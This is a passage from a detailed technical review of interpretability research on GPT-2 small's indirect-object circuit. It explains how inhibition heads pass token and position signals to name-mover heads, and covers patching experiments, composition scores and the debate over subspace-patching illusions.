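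The circuit and the full model behaved similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, such as all the name movers, from both. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. The largest gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference.

These sets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Each of the four sets they list contains at least one previous-token head and one induction head, but only one set contains an inhibition head. The account may therefore be less complete about how the model detects the repetition than about how the inhibition heads use it. But there are only four sets, and each also includes a name mover or a negative head.

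The researchers also built a smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three heads that act only through the keys. It came about as close to the full model's average performance as the larger circuit did. But when they removed random sets of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the full model performed much better, which showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. When they searched for the most damaging sets to remove, both circuits had similarly large gaps from the full model. Matching the full model's average performance is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete, and the case for the inhibition heads rests more on the experiments that patched particular routes.

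### Repeating the correct name

If GPT-2 small avoids predicting a name because it occurs twice, repeating the correct name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions the correct name again. In one passage, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day (the added sentence), and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The average logit difference between the correct and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%.

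When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model ranked the wrong name higher only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the problem.

The result supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, but the model still preferred the correct name in more than three quarters of cases. Discarding every repeated name would have left none to choose from. The model must therefore also use some other difference between the two names, such as how often, where or how recently each one occurred, but Wang and colleagues did not identify which.

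In passages that mention both names twice, Wang and colleagues observed that the inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither the ordinary test sentences nor the three-name sentences contain a second mention of the correct name, so the path patching experiments could not show what the heads do with it. They also acknowledged that someone could have found these passages without knowing the circuit.

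### Why do the inhibition heads attend to S2?

Wang and colleagues listed the inhibition heads' attention patterns among the things they did not understand. They had found no head with a significant effect on these heads' queries, but their choice of altered prompt limits what can be concluded from that result. The altered prompts, the three-name sentences, also have a name in the position of S2 and the same word at END. If an inhibition head's query matches the subject of the latest clause, it will be much the same on both prompts, and patching it will change little. The experiment is therefore evidence against heads that bring information about the repetition into the query, but it could easily have missed heads that make the query match a subject, or any name.

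Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 may partly explain the attention to the second "Mary" by changing the keys so that a repeated name better matches the inhibition heads' queries. No experiment has tested this on the passages that repeat both names. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, whose method needs no altered prompt, found that head 2.8 also contributes to the attention of head 8.6. Head 2.8 attends to the verb and is not among the 26 heads in the original circuit.

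## Does the inhibition signal name a token or a position?

The four inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention away from the first "John". Wang and colleagues distinguished two kinds of information in the name movers' queries that could cause this shift. The token signal is the repeated name itself, which would lower the score of any position that holds "John". The position signal is the position where that name first appeared, which would lower the score of that position whatever word it holds.

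The key at "John" must carry the name's identity for a token signal to work, and its position for a position signal to work. A token signal should also reduce attention to both S1 and S2, since "John" occurs at both, while a signal about the position of S1 need only affect S1. But in the ordinary test sentence, both signals reduce attention to S1, and removing the inhibition heads' output removes both at once.

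### Six kinds of altered sentence

Wang and colleagues separated the token and position signals by taking the inhibition heads' output from sentences in which the two conflict. They made these sentences by replacing the names with random ones, swapping the first two names, or making the other name the subject of the second clause. Combining these changes can keep, randomise or invert the token signal, and keep or invert the position signal.

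For each kind of sentence, they replaced the outputs of all four inhibition heads in the original run and recomputed everything after them. Unlike path patching, this includes every route from the inhibition heads to the output.

In the table, the original sentence always has the names Mary, John and John, in that order. The first column gives an example of the names in the sentence that supplied the inhibition heads' output. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

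| Names in the altered sentence | Token signal | Position signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice, Tom, Tom | random | original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | inverted | original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | original | inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Tom, Alice, Tom | random | inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
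| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the fourth row, the altered sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, so the token signal still counts against John. But John now comes first, and the first name in the original sentence is Mary, so the position signal counts against Mary. The logit difference falls to −0.99, so the model gives John a higher logit than Mary even though the token signal is unchanged.

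The third row has the opposite conflict, with the token signal counting against Mary and the position signal against John. Mary's logit is still 1.77 higher than John's, so the position signal outweighs the token signal in both conflicts. In the second row, where the token signal refers to a name that isn't in the original sentence, the position signal alone keeps about 69% of the original logit difference.

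When Wang and colleagues inverted both signals, the name movers attended to S1 instead of the correct name and copied it. They concluded that the two signals together account for the whole average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names.

The two signals also come from different sources. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered it in the inhibition heads. Replacing those earlier heads' outputs with ones from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. So the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal but very little of the token signal. The inhibition heads may get the name more directly, since they attend to S2, where the residual stream already contains "John".

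### Adding the two effects

Wang and colleagues summarised the six results with a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here "position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. "Token" is 1 for the original signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted signal. With both inverted, the sum is −2.31 − 0.99 = −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. With only the position inverted, the sum is −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The researchers report a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference.

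All six measured values are higher than the fitted ones, by 0.28 on average, so the formula lacks a constant. Adding 0.28 to every fitted value reduces the largest error from 0.45 to 0.17. The constant represents a small preference for the correct name that stays the same whichever signals the inhibition heads carry. This is plausible because the rest of the model still processes the original sentence.

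Adding the effects of the two signals doesn't fit the results exactly, even with a constant term. Inverting the token signal lowers the logit difference by 1.78 when the position signal is original and by 2.17 when it is inverted. If the effects were additive, these numbers would be equal. An exact sum would be surprising, since the signals change attention scores and the softmax that converts scores into weights is nonlinear. But the discrepancy is small compared with the effect of inverting the position signal, which is between 4.4 and 4.9 for every kind of token signal.

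The two coefficients also measure different things. A random name makes the token signal uninformative, but the position signal always favours one name or the other because every altered sentence has a repeated name in one of the two places. The experiment therefore shows how well the position signal works without a useful token signal, but not how well the token signal works alone.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the interventions on their own sentences. They obtained coefficients of 2.005 for position and 0.768 for token, so position again had more than twice the effect. The constant was close to zero (0.048), which suggests that the leftover preference for the correct name depends on the choice of sentences.

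### What counts as a position?

The position signal does not seem to be an absolute position, such as "the fourth token". Wang and colleagues replaced the inhibition heads' output with the same heads' output from sentences with more text at the beginning, and the logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. An absolute position from those sentences would have been wrong for the original one.

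They guessed that most of the signal was instead the distance between S1 and S2. The test with longer beginnings kept this distance constant, so it couldn't confirm the guess. The six kinds of altered sentence couldn't confirm it either, because they never changed the distance alone. All 15 templates join the two names with "and", so moving the repeated name from second place to first always moves it two tokens further from S2 and from after "and" to before it.

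Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that whether a name comes before or after "and" matters most. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text in which it is active. Kissane and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small.

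The researchers began with layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5, and removed the features at S2 one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. The same three stood out when the researchers removed features only from the input to the inhibition heads' values. All three respond to repeated tokens. Two seem to mark a token whose earlier mention came before "and", and the third seems to mark one whose earlier mention came after "and". The researchers found similar features in layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, and in layer 3, which contains duplicate token head 3.0.

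The labels for these features came from a quick look at example text, so Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without the autoencoders. They changed three things about the prompt at once:

- They replaced every name with a random one.
- They added filler text at the beginning, which changed the absolute positions.
- They added filler text between S1 and S2, which changed the distance.

The altered prompt kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The researchers inserted its attention outputs from layers 5 and 6 at S2 into the original run. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. So neither the distance between the two mentions nor the name itself can be an important part of what these layers contribute at S2.

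In a second test, they changed only "and" to "alongside". The order of the names and the distance between the mentions stayed the same, but only 43% of the logit difference remained. A signal that encoded only whether the repeated name came first or second should still have worked after this change. Five other replacements left between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus") of the logit difference, and the average over all six was about 42%.

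Kissane and colleagues hypothesised that which side of "and" a name is on alone determines the position signal. Their results support a weaker claim, since a substantial part of the effect remains without "and". Some replacements may partly function like "and", and "plus", which is close to it in meaning, preserved the most. The percentages are also harder to interpret because the baseline sets two layers' outputs to zero. This removes everything those layers normally write at S2, including information unrelated to position, so part of the 43% may come from restoring that information. Some replacements also make odd sentences, which could affect the model in other ways.

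The induction heads' attention patterns suggest how information about "and" could reach S2. These heads attend from S2 to the word after S1. If John is the repeated name, that word is "went" in "Mary and John went" but "and" in "John and Mary went". An induction head could therefore copy information from "and" to record that the repeated name came before it. This is an inference from the attention patterns, and it doesn't explain as easily how the heads record that the repeated name came after "and".

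The result corrects Wang and colleagues' guess about distance and makes their account of the position signal more specific, but it doesn't overturn their six measurements. In their sentences, inverting the position signal always meant moving the repeated name to the other side of "and", and the coefficient of 2.31 measures the effect of that move.

The evidence about "and" mostly concerns what the inhibition heads receive. Replacing attention outputs with the autoencoders' reconstructions left the logit difference roughly unchanged in layers 1 to 6, but lowered it noticeably in layers 7 and 8, where the inhibition heads are. Kissane and colleagues therefore couldn't use the autoencoders to describe what those heads write. They traced the layer 5 features through head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 and found that the features lower the second name's score if it is the repeated name, as "inhibition"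 suggests, but raise it if it is the correct one.

### Names and positions in the name movers' queries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, examined the same heads with features that they defined in advance. They labelled each prompt with its correct name, its repeated name and which of the two came first. To get the vector for a label such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged a head's activations over all prompts with that label and subtracted the average over all prompts. They could then approximate any activation a as

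a ≈ average + correct name + repeated name + position

where each of the last three terms is the vector for that prompt's label. They called the resulting set of vectors a supervised dictionary. They computed these from 20,000 prompts for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the original circuit, and used another 5,000 prompts to check them.

To test the vectors, Makelov and colleagues edited activations by subtracting one label's vector and adding another's. They compared the model's prediction after this edit with its prediction when they instead inserted activations from a prompt that had the new label. The two predictions matched more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit they tested. This is weak evidence for the repeated name, because the unedited model often made the same prediction.

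The sum treats a name and its position as separate contributions. Makelov and colleagues also tried a more flexible version, in which the same name could have one vector when it came first and an unrelated one when it came second. This version produced nearly the same approximations, and its vectors behaved much like a name vector plus a shared position vector. This fits Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the token and position effects roughly add up. Labelling the prompts by their first, second and third names worked poorly.

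The researchers also used the dictionaries to split a name mover's attention scores into contributions from pairs of labels, one in the query and one in the key. For head 10.0, most pairs contributed almost nothing. The repeated name in the query lowered the score of the same name at S1, as expected of a token signal. The position label in the query also interacted with position information in the keys at both names, which a position signal requires.

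In a third, unexpected interaction, the correct name in the query of head 10.0 lowered the score of the correct name in the sentence. The inhibition heads contribute the repeated name and the position to this query, but no significant information about the correct name. That information comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which copy the correct name to END before head 10.0 reads the residual stream. Because the name information in the query lowers the scores of both names, Makelov and colleagues concluded that head 10.0 effectively distinguishes them by position alone.

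Heads 9.6 and 9.9 show no such penalty on the correct name, so the token signal can still help them select it. The coefficients in Wang and colleagues' sum therefore combine the responses of heads that use the two signals differently. Removing either name from head 10.0's query changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the name information there still has an effect.

We can't tell from these dictionaries whether "position" means order or the side of "and". The position label records only which name came first, and all three templates that Makelov and colleagues used join the names with "and", so the first name is always the one before it. The label has only two values, so a single direction could encode it, whereas identifying a name among hundreds takes more than one.

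Makelov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the queries of head 10.0, without giving them the labels. Across a wide range of training settings, the autoencoders often found a feature for almost every correct name, but never for more than 22 of the repeated names. The vectors for the correct names are slightly larger, and when the researchers subtracted part of these vectors from the activations, features for more of the repeated names appeared. An autoencoder can therefore miss a name that the query contains and the model uses. Kissane and colleagues' two tests of the "and" hypothesis avoid this problem because they replaced the attention outputs directly.

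## Where is the inhibition signal written, and can the weights alone reveal it?

An inhibition head can change a name mover's query only along directions that the inhibition head writes and the name mover reads. Both sets of directions depend only on the weights, so a researcher could in principle find the connection without running the model on any text.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021. An inhibition head that attends to a position with residual stream x writes W_OV x at END. The name mover's QK matrix then acts on that output, so the product of the two matrices determines what the inhibition head can contribute to the name mover's attention scores through the query. The composition score measures the size of this product relative to the sizes of the two matrices:

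CS = ‖M W_OV‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_OV belongs to the earlier head, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines M as the later head's QK matrix for key composition, the transpose of that matrix for query composition, and the later head's OV matrix for value composition. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed 1. Two matrices of this size with unrelated directions would typically score about 1/√768, or 0.036.

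The score is informative in very small models. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked it as a two-layer transformer trained, and could follow connections forming between previous-token heads and induction heads. It works poorly in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues reported in *Talking Heads* (2024) that heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random ones.

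They got clearer results by splitting each OV matrix with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_OV = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part reads the residual stream along one input direction, v_i, and writes along one output direction, u_i, with strength s_i. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts. Their input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are their output directions. Each part has its own composition score with the later head, and the score of the whole head follows from these:

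CS² = Σ_i p_i CS_i², where p_i = s_i² / Σ_j s_j²

The squared score of a head is therefore a weighted average of its parts' squared scores, so one strong connection may barely raise it. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong parts, of which 63 score 0.036 and one scores 0.2. The head scores 0.044, hardly more than an unrelated head. If the connected part is weaker than the others, it counts for even less. Measurements on real prompts have a similar problem. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* found that earlier heads' contributions to the name movers' attention scores were very noisy until it separated them by singular direction.

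### Which parts stand out?

Merullo and colleagues numbered the parts of each head from strongest to weakest, starting at zero, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest part of head 8.6. Its composition score with name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the 64 parts of 8.6. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one part that scored far above the rest, such as 7.9.6 in head 7.9 and 8.10.1 in head 8.10.

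The method also found a connection through values. Two parts of duplicate token head 3.0 scored much higher than its other parts with 7.9.6. On long sequences of random tokens, the directions of these two parts separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. But no part stood out for the key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so the weights did not reveal every connection that path patching had found.

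The weights can also point to the wrong kind of head. When the researchers searched all the heads before layer 9 for parts that compose with 9.9, the strongest was 8.3.0, part of head 8.3, which is outside the original circuit. Removing 8.3.0 changed 9.9's preference between the two names by less than 0.01 in attention weight. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that would fit as the next token. After "eat" or "drink", for example, it gave a suitable noun from earlier in the text about 35% of its attention, and an unsuitable one about 5%. Adding a multiple of its output direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 was attending to, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and not in every example.

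Ranking heads by the weights alone would thus have put 8.3 above all four inhibition heads. The composition score is a norm and has no sign, so it can't show whether a head raises or lowers attention to a token. It also doesn't depend on the text. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which builds on this decomposition, adds that a head passes information between two tokens only when their residual streams activate the right singular directions. The weights show which connections are possible, but finding out which ones the model uses, and what for, requires experiments on prompts.

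Other researchers have since built on this approach. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses a different measure of how closely two heads' weights are related. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads into directions with separate functions, and attributes at least three functions to name mover 9.6.

### Removing and scaling single directions

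To test whether the high-scoring parts affect the name movers, Merullo and colleagues set the strength of one part to zero, rebuilt the head's weights and ran the edited model on the name task. They measured the attention gap, which is head 9.9's attention weight on the correct name minus its weight on S1. The gap averaged about 0.7 in the unedited model. Removing the part with the highest composition score usually reduced the gap by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect.

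These are sizeable reductions for one part out of the 256 in the four heads. The researchers also did the reverse, keeping only the top-scoring part of each inhibition head. This left a gap of about 0.3, more than 40% of the original. Keeping the strongest part of each head instead left a gap of only 0.04. The inhibition signal is therefore concentrated in a few directions, and these are not the directions in which the heads can write most strongly. But removing the other 252 parts eliminated more than half of the gap, so the four top-scoring parts do not account for all of it.

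Next, they replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a vector along the output direction of 8.10.1, and varied its length and sign. They used 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Negative multiples shifted 9.9's attention away from the first name and positive multiples shifted it away from the second, whichever name was repeated. The inserted vector contained nothing from the sentence, so 8.10 could not have been passing on a particular name. Random heads and part 8.3.0 did not have the same effect.

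This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the position signal outweighs the token signal. It also confirms that head 9.9's keys at the two names differ in a consistent way, as a position signal requires.

The researchers found a similar arrangement in Pythia-160m, where inhibition head 6.6 acts on a mover head, 9.5, mainly through part 6.6.2. They took this part from the fully trained model and applied it to the same head at earlier points in training. Adding it strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition. Rotary position encoding makes the method harder to apply to query and key composition.

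### Selecting an item from a list

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are often active in lists, where they attend from a comma to earlier items. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested whether the heads' directions can select among more than two items. Each prompt names some objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small does poorly on long lists and tends to answer with the last object, whether or not it is correct.

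Scaling one head's direction could make head 9.9 attend to the first object or the last, but not to each of those in between. The formula for attention scores suggests why. Adding α times a fixed vector to the query changes each object's score by α times a number that depends on its key. The object with the highest number gets the most attention when α is large and positive, and the one with the lowest number does when α is large and negative. An object whose number is in between can get the most attention only over a limited range of α, if at all.

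The researchers then varied three of the leading directions together, leaving out head 7.3. They tried 21 values along each direction, for 9,261 combinations in total, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most. The combinations formed a distinct region for each object, with the middle objects in wedges between the first and the last. Each extra object added a wedge, but at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to break up.

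When the researchers set the three directions to values from the correct object's region, accuracy on three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on four. They had to know the correct object's place in the list to choose these values, so the experiment shows that the three directions can select an item, but not that the model could determine which item to select.

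Merullo and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small fails on long lists partly because too many items crowd into this space. The regions do break up as accuracy falls, but there could be other explanations. For example, if the keys of the middle objects are too similar, the regions would shrink even if the inhibition heads could write in more directions. The OPT and Pythia models the researchers tested, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as the lists grew, though more slowly. The researchers did not test whether those models select items the same way GPT-2 small does.

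### Can patching a direction create its own effect?

Experiments like these change an activation only along a chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a change can affect the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden numbers. It turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the output equals the input. The first hidden number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, and the third does all the work. Now run the network on the input 1, and patch in the hidden state for the input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 only:

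- The two hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
- The part of this difference that lies along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
- The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now gives the answer for the input 5, even though h₃, which holds its record of the input, is still 1. The patch picked up the difference between the two runs from h₁, which is disconnected from the output, and transferred it to h₂, which is normally dormant.

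Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed in which of the two names came first. To find directions to patch, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer as intended. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task, and the residual stream at END just after that layer. They also used gradients to calculate the direction in that residual stream that most shifts the name movers' attention between the names.

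In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference means that the correct and wrong names have equal logits on average, and a larger fall means that the wrong name has the higher average logit. The last column shows how often the model answered with the wrong name.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
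| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching the trained MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. A direction trained in an MLP with random weights had a stronger effect, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on what the real MLP has learned.

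The trained direction in the residual stream appears genuine. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions, and the inhibition heads were the only components whose output along it depended on the order of the names. This is direct evidence that several inhibition heads write the position signal along a shared direction at END, and that the name movers' queries read it from there.

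### The dispute about illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They pointed out that (0, 0, 1), the direction that the three-number network uses, also fails the test for disconnected parts. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching along the full direction changes it to 5. A direction can therefore lose most of its effect in this test and still be the one that the network uses.

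Wu and colleagues also argued that a direction that switches 4.2% of the answers is not a real finding. The logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting switched answers is too strict a test for a single component, because several components share the task. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this. Directions trained in single heads of layer 8 switched none of the answers, although a direction in the residual stream after that layer switched about 70%. Judged by switched answers alone, inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 would not matter.

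The two sides also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two directions with real effects that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights. Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case of such cancellation a discovery about the network rather than an illusion.

The problem is more general. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that several common interventions produce activations unlike those the model produces by itself. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a normally unused pathway.

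Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing every such patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. If patching a part has a larger effect than patching the whole, the rest of the activation must be pushing the output back, at least to a first approximation. Directions trained to have a large effect often exceed the whole. Both trained directions in the table do, including the one in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. But in the three-number network, the misleading patch has exactly the same effect as patching everything. The comparison therefore shows how much of an effect the network itself produces, but it can't identify a misleading direction on its own.

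### Are the inhibition directions genuine?

Merullo and colleagues responded to the objection by patching the inhibition heads' leading directions between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched 35% of the answers. They compared these figures with two of the table's results, −8% and 0.0% for what they called a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for the gradient direction.

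The first comparison is weak because its baseline patches the whole layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the task. Even the misleading MLP direction does better than this baseline. The gradient direction is a better comparison, although it lies in the residual stream and so can pick up the output of every earlier component.

A better comparison for the directions is the whole output of the inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues inverted only the position signal in these outputs, the logit difference fell by 128%, from 3.55 to −0.99. The leading directions therefore have about three quarters of their heads' effect. This figure is rough because the two experiments used different sentences, but there is no sign of the excess that the trained directions show.

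The researchers also took the directions from the weights the inhibition heads write with, which is reassuring because it means the directions were not trained to change the answer. In the three-number network, the weights write only along (1, 0, 1), so splitting them could never produce the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

However, an inhibition head can write in 64 directions, and some of these may be dormant on the test sentences or have effects that cancel. The removal experiments don't exclude this, because deleting a direction can change the output even when the network normally makes no use of it. In the three-number network, deleting the part of the hidden state along the misleading direction changes the output from x to 0. The scaling experiments don't exclude it either, because the researchers chose how much to write. A stricter test would patch the leading part of each head,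 its other 63 parts and its whole output on the same sentences, and check whether the other parts counteract the leading one.

The reply therefore makes a dormant pathway unlikely to be the main explanation, though one may still contribute. Patching these directions removes nearly all of the model's average preference for the correct name, but the model switches to the other name in only 35% of cases, which limits how much the directions can explain.

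## How is an inhibition head told apart from a head that writes content?

A head can raise GPT-2 small's logit for "Mary" relative to "John" in two ways. A content head writes a vector that the unembedding matrix turns directly into a higher or lower logit for one of the names. An inhibition head changes a later head's query, and the later head then copies the right name. Replacing either head's output can lower the logit difference by the same amount, so the size of the drop isn't enough to tell the two apart.

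The heads' names add to the confusion because "negative" and "inhibition" both suggest that something goes down. Negative head 10.7 attends to "Mary", the correct answer in the test sentence, and lowers its logit. Inhibition head 8.6 attends to the second "John" and lowers the name movers' attention to the first "John", which helps the model predict "Mary".

Four measurements distinguish the main types of head that act at END. Most results in this table come from 2022 experiments by Wang and colleagues, who also named the types. The last column also draws on later work.

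| Heads | Where they look from END | Direct effect on the logit difference | What the OV matrix does with the attended token | Effect through later queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | IO | Raise it | Raises its logit | Negative heads attend more to the copied name, backup heads less |
| Negative: 10.7, 11.10 | IO | Lower it | Lowers its logit | 10.7 reduces the suppression by 11.10 |
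| Backup: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Small, until the name movers are removed | Raises its logit in most of these heads | Unknown |
| Inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S2 | Small | Passes on which name is repeated and where it first occurred | Name movers attend less to S1 |

No single column is enough to classify a head. Name movers and negative heads attend to the same position, and backup heads and inhibition heads both typically have a small direct effect.

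The backup heads are the least uniform group. After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. On the intact model, heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 prefers the first "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe it as copying that name in the main text, but as writing negatively in an appendix.

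### Copy scores

Wang and colleagues calculated a copy score from the weights to find out what a head does with a name it attends to. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and applied the final layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix. This gives the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the five highest logits.

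All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The same calculation with the sign of the OV matrix reversed gave 98% for the negative heads and 12% for an average head, so the negative heads lower the logits of names about as reliably as the name movers raise them.

A high copy score in either direction identifies a content head, but a low score isn't enough to identify an inhibition head. A head with a low score could be irrelevant to the task. It could also be passing on a name's identity along directions that have little effect through the unembedding matrix but that a later head uses to form its query. The token signal might be carried this way. The calculation also misses part of the position signal, because that part depends on duplicate token head 3.0 and the induction heads, which write at S2 only after the point where the calculation takes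 its input.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tests copying more directly with an intervention. For a period early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name to the correct one. The researchers selected a set of heads that contributed to this error and replaced only the values these heads read at S1 with values from a prompt that had the other name there. In all four models tested, the heads' contribution shifted from the repeated name towards the substituted one. A head that raised the repeated name's logit for some unrelated reason would not have followed the substitution.

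### Holding later attention fixed

The most decisive test is to change a head's output while keeping where later heads look fixed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, called a version of this "pattern-preserving" ablation. They ran the model once to save every head's attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the heads forced to use the saved weights. Later heads could still copy different content, but only from the same places and in the same proportions.

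Let L be the logit difference, a the head's original output and A the attention weights of all later heads. Replacing a with a′ normally changes those weights to A′. The total effect of the replacement is L(a′, A′) − L(a, A), and two further runs help to break it down:

content effect = L(a′, A) − L(a, A)

routing effect = L(a, A′) − L(a, A)

A pure inhibition head would have zero content effect, and its routing effect would equal the total effect. The reverse would be true of a head that only writes to the logits. The two effects need not add up to the total, since a later head may attend to a new position and also read different content there. If their sum differs greatly from the total, the head's influence doesn't divide neatly into content and routing.

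Wang and colleagues' path patching changed only the name movers' queries, so it measures something close to the inhibition heads' routing effect. The resulting fall in the logit difference shows that this effect is substantial. They didn't run the test with fixed attention on the inhibition heads, and the patching result doesn't rule out a content effect as well.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) applied both halves of the test to newer models. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions with and without a passage arguing for a wrong option. In Llama-3 8B, the switch to the wrong answer depended heavily on head 17.24, which copies whichever option it attends to. On prompts where the passage had changed the answer, replacing this head's whole output with its output from the prompt without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by 47.28 percentage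 points. Replacing only its attention weights raised it by 42.10 points, 89% as much.

Patching earlier attention layers also changed the answers. Holding the attention weights of heads like 17.24 at their original values removed most of this effect, and transferring only the changed weights to a fresh run restored much of it. The earlier layers therefore act mainly by controlling where the later heads look, and they do this by changing the keys at the option tokens. Holding attention fixed separates routing from content, but path patching is still needed to tell whether the routing works through queries or keys.

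### Did one name fall or the other rise?

The logit difference goes up by the same amount whether the correct name's logit rises or the repeated name's logit falls. Looking at each logit separately doesn't fully distinguish these cases, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the comparison also needs a third name.

Dahiya and Blondin used a "three-name margin", which is the correct name's logit minus the larger of the repeated name's logit and the logit of a name that isn't in the prompt. Suppose the logits are 15 for Mary (the correct name), 14 for John (the repeated name) and 12 for Alice (not in the prompt). The logit difference and the margin are then both 1.

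| Change | Logit difference | Three-name margin | Mary minus Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| John falls by 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mary rises by 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

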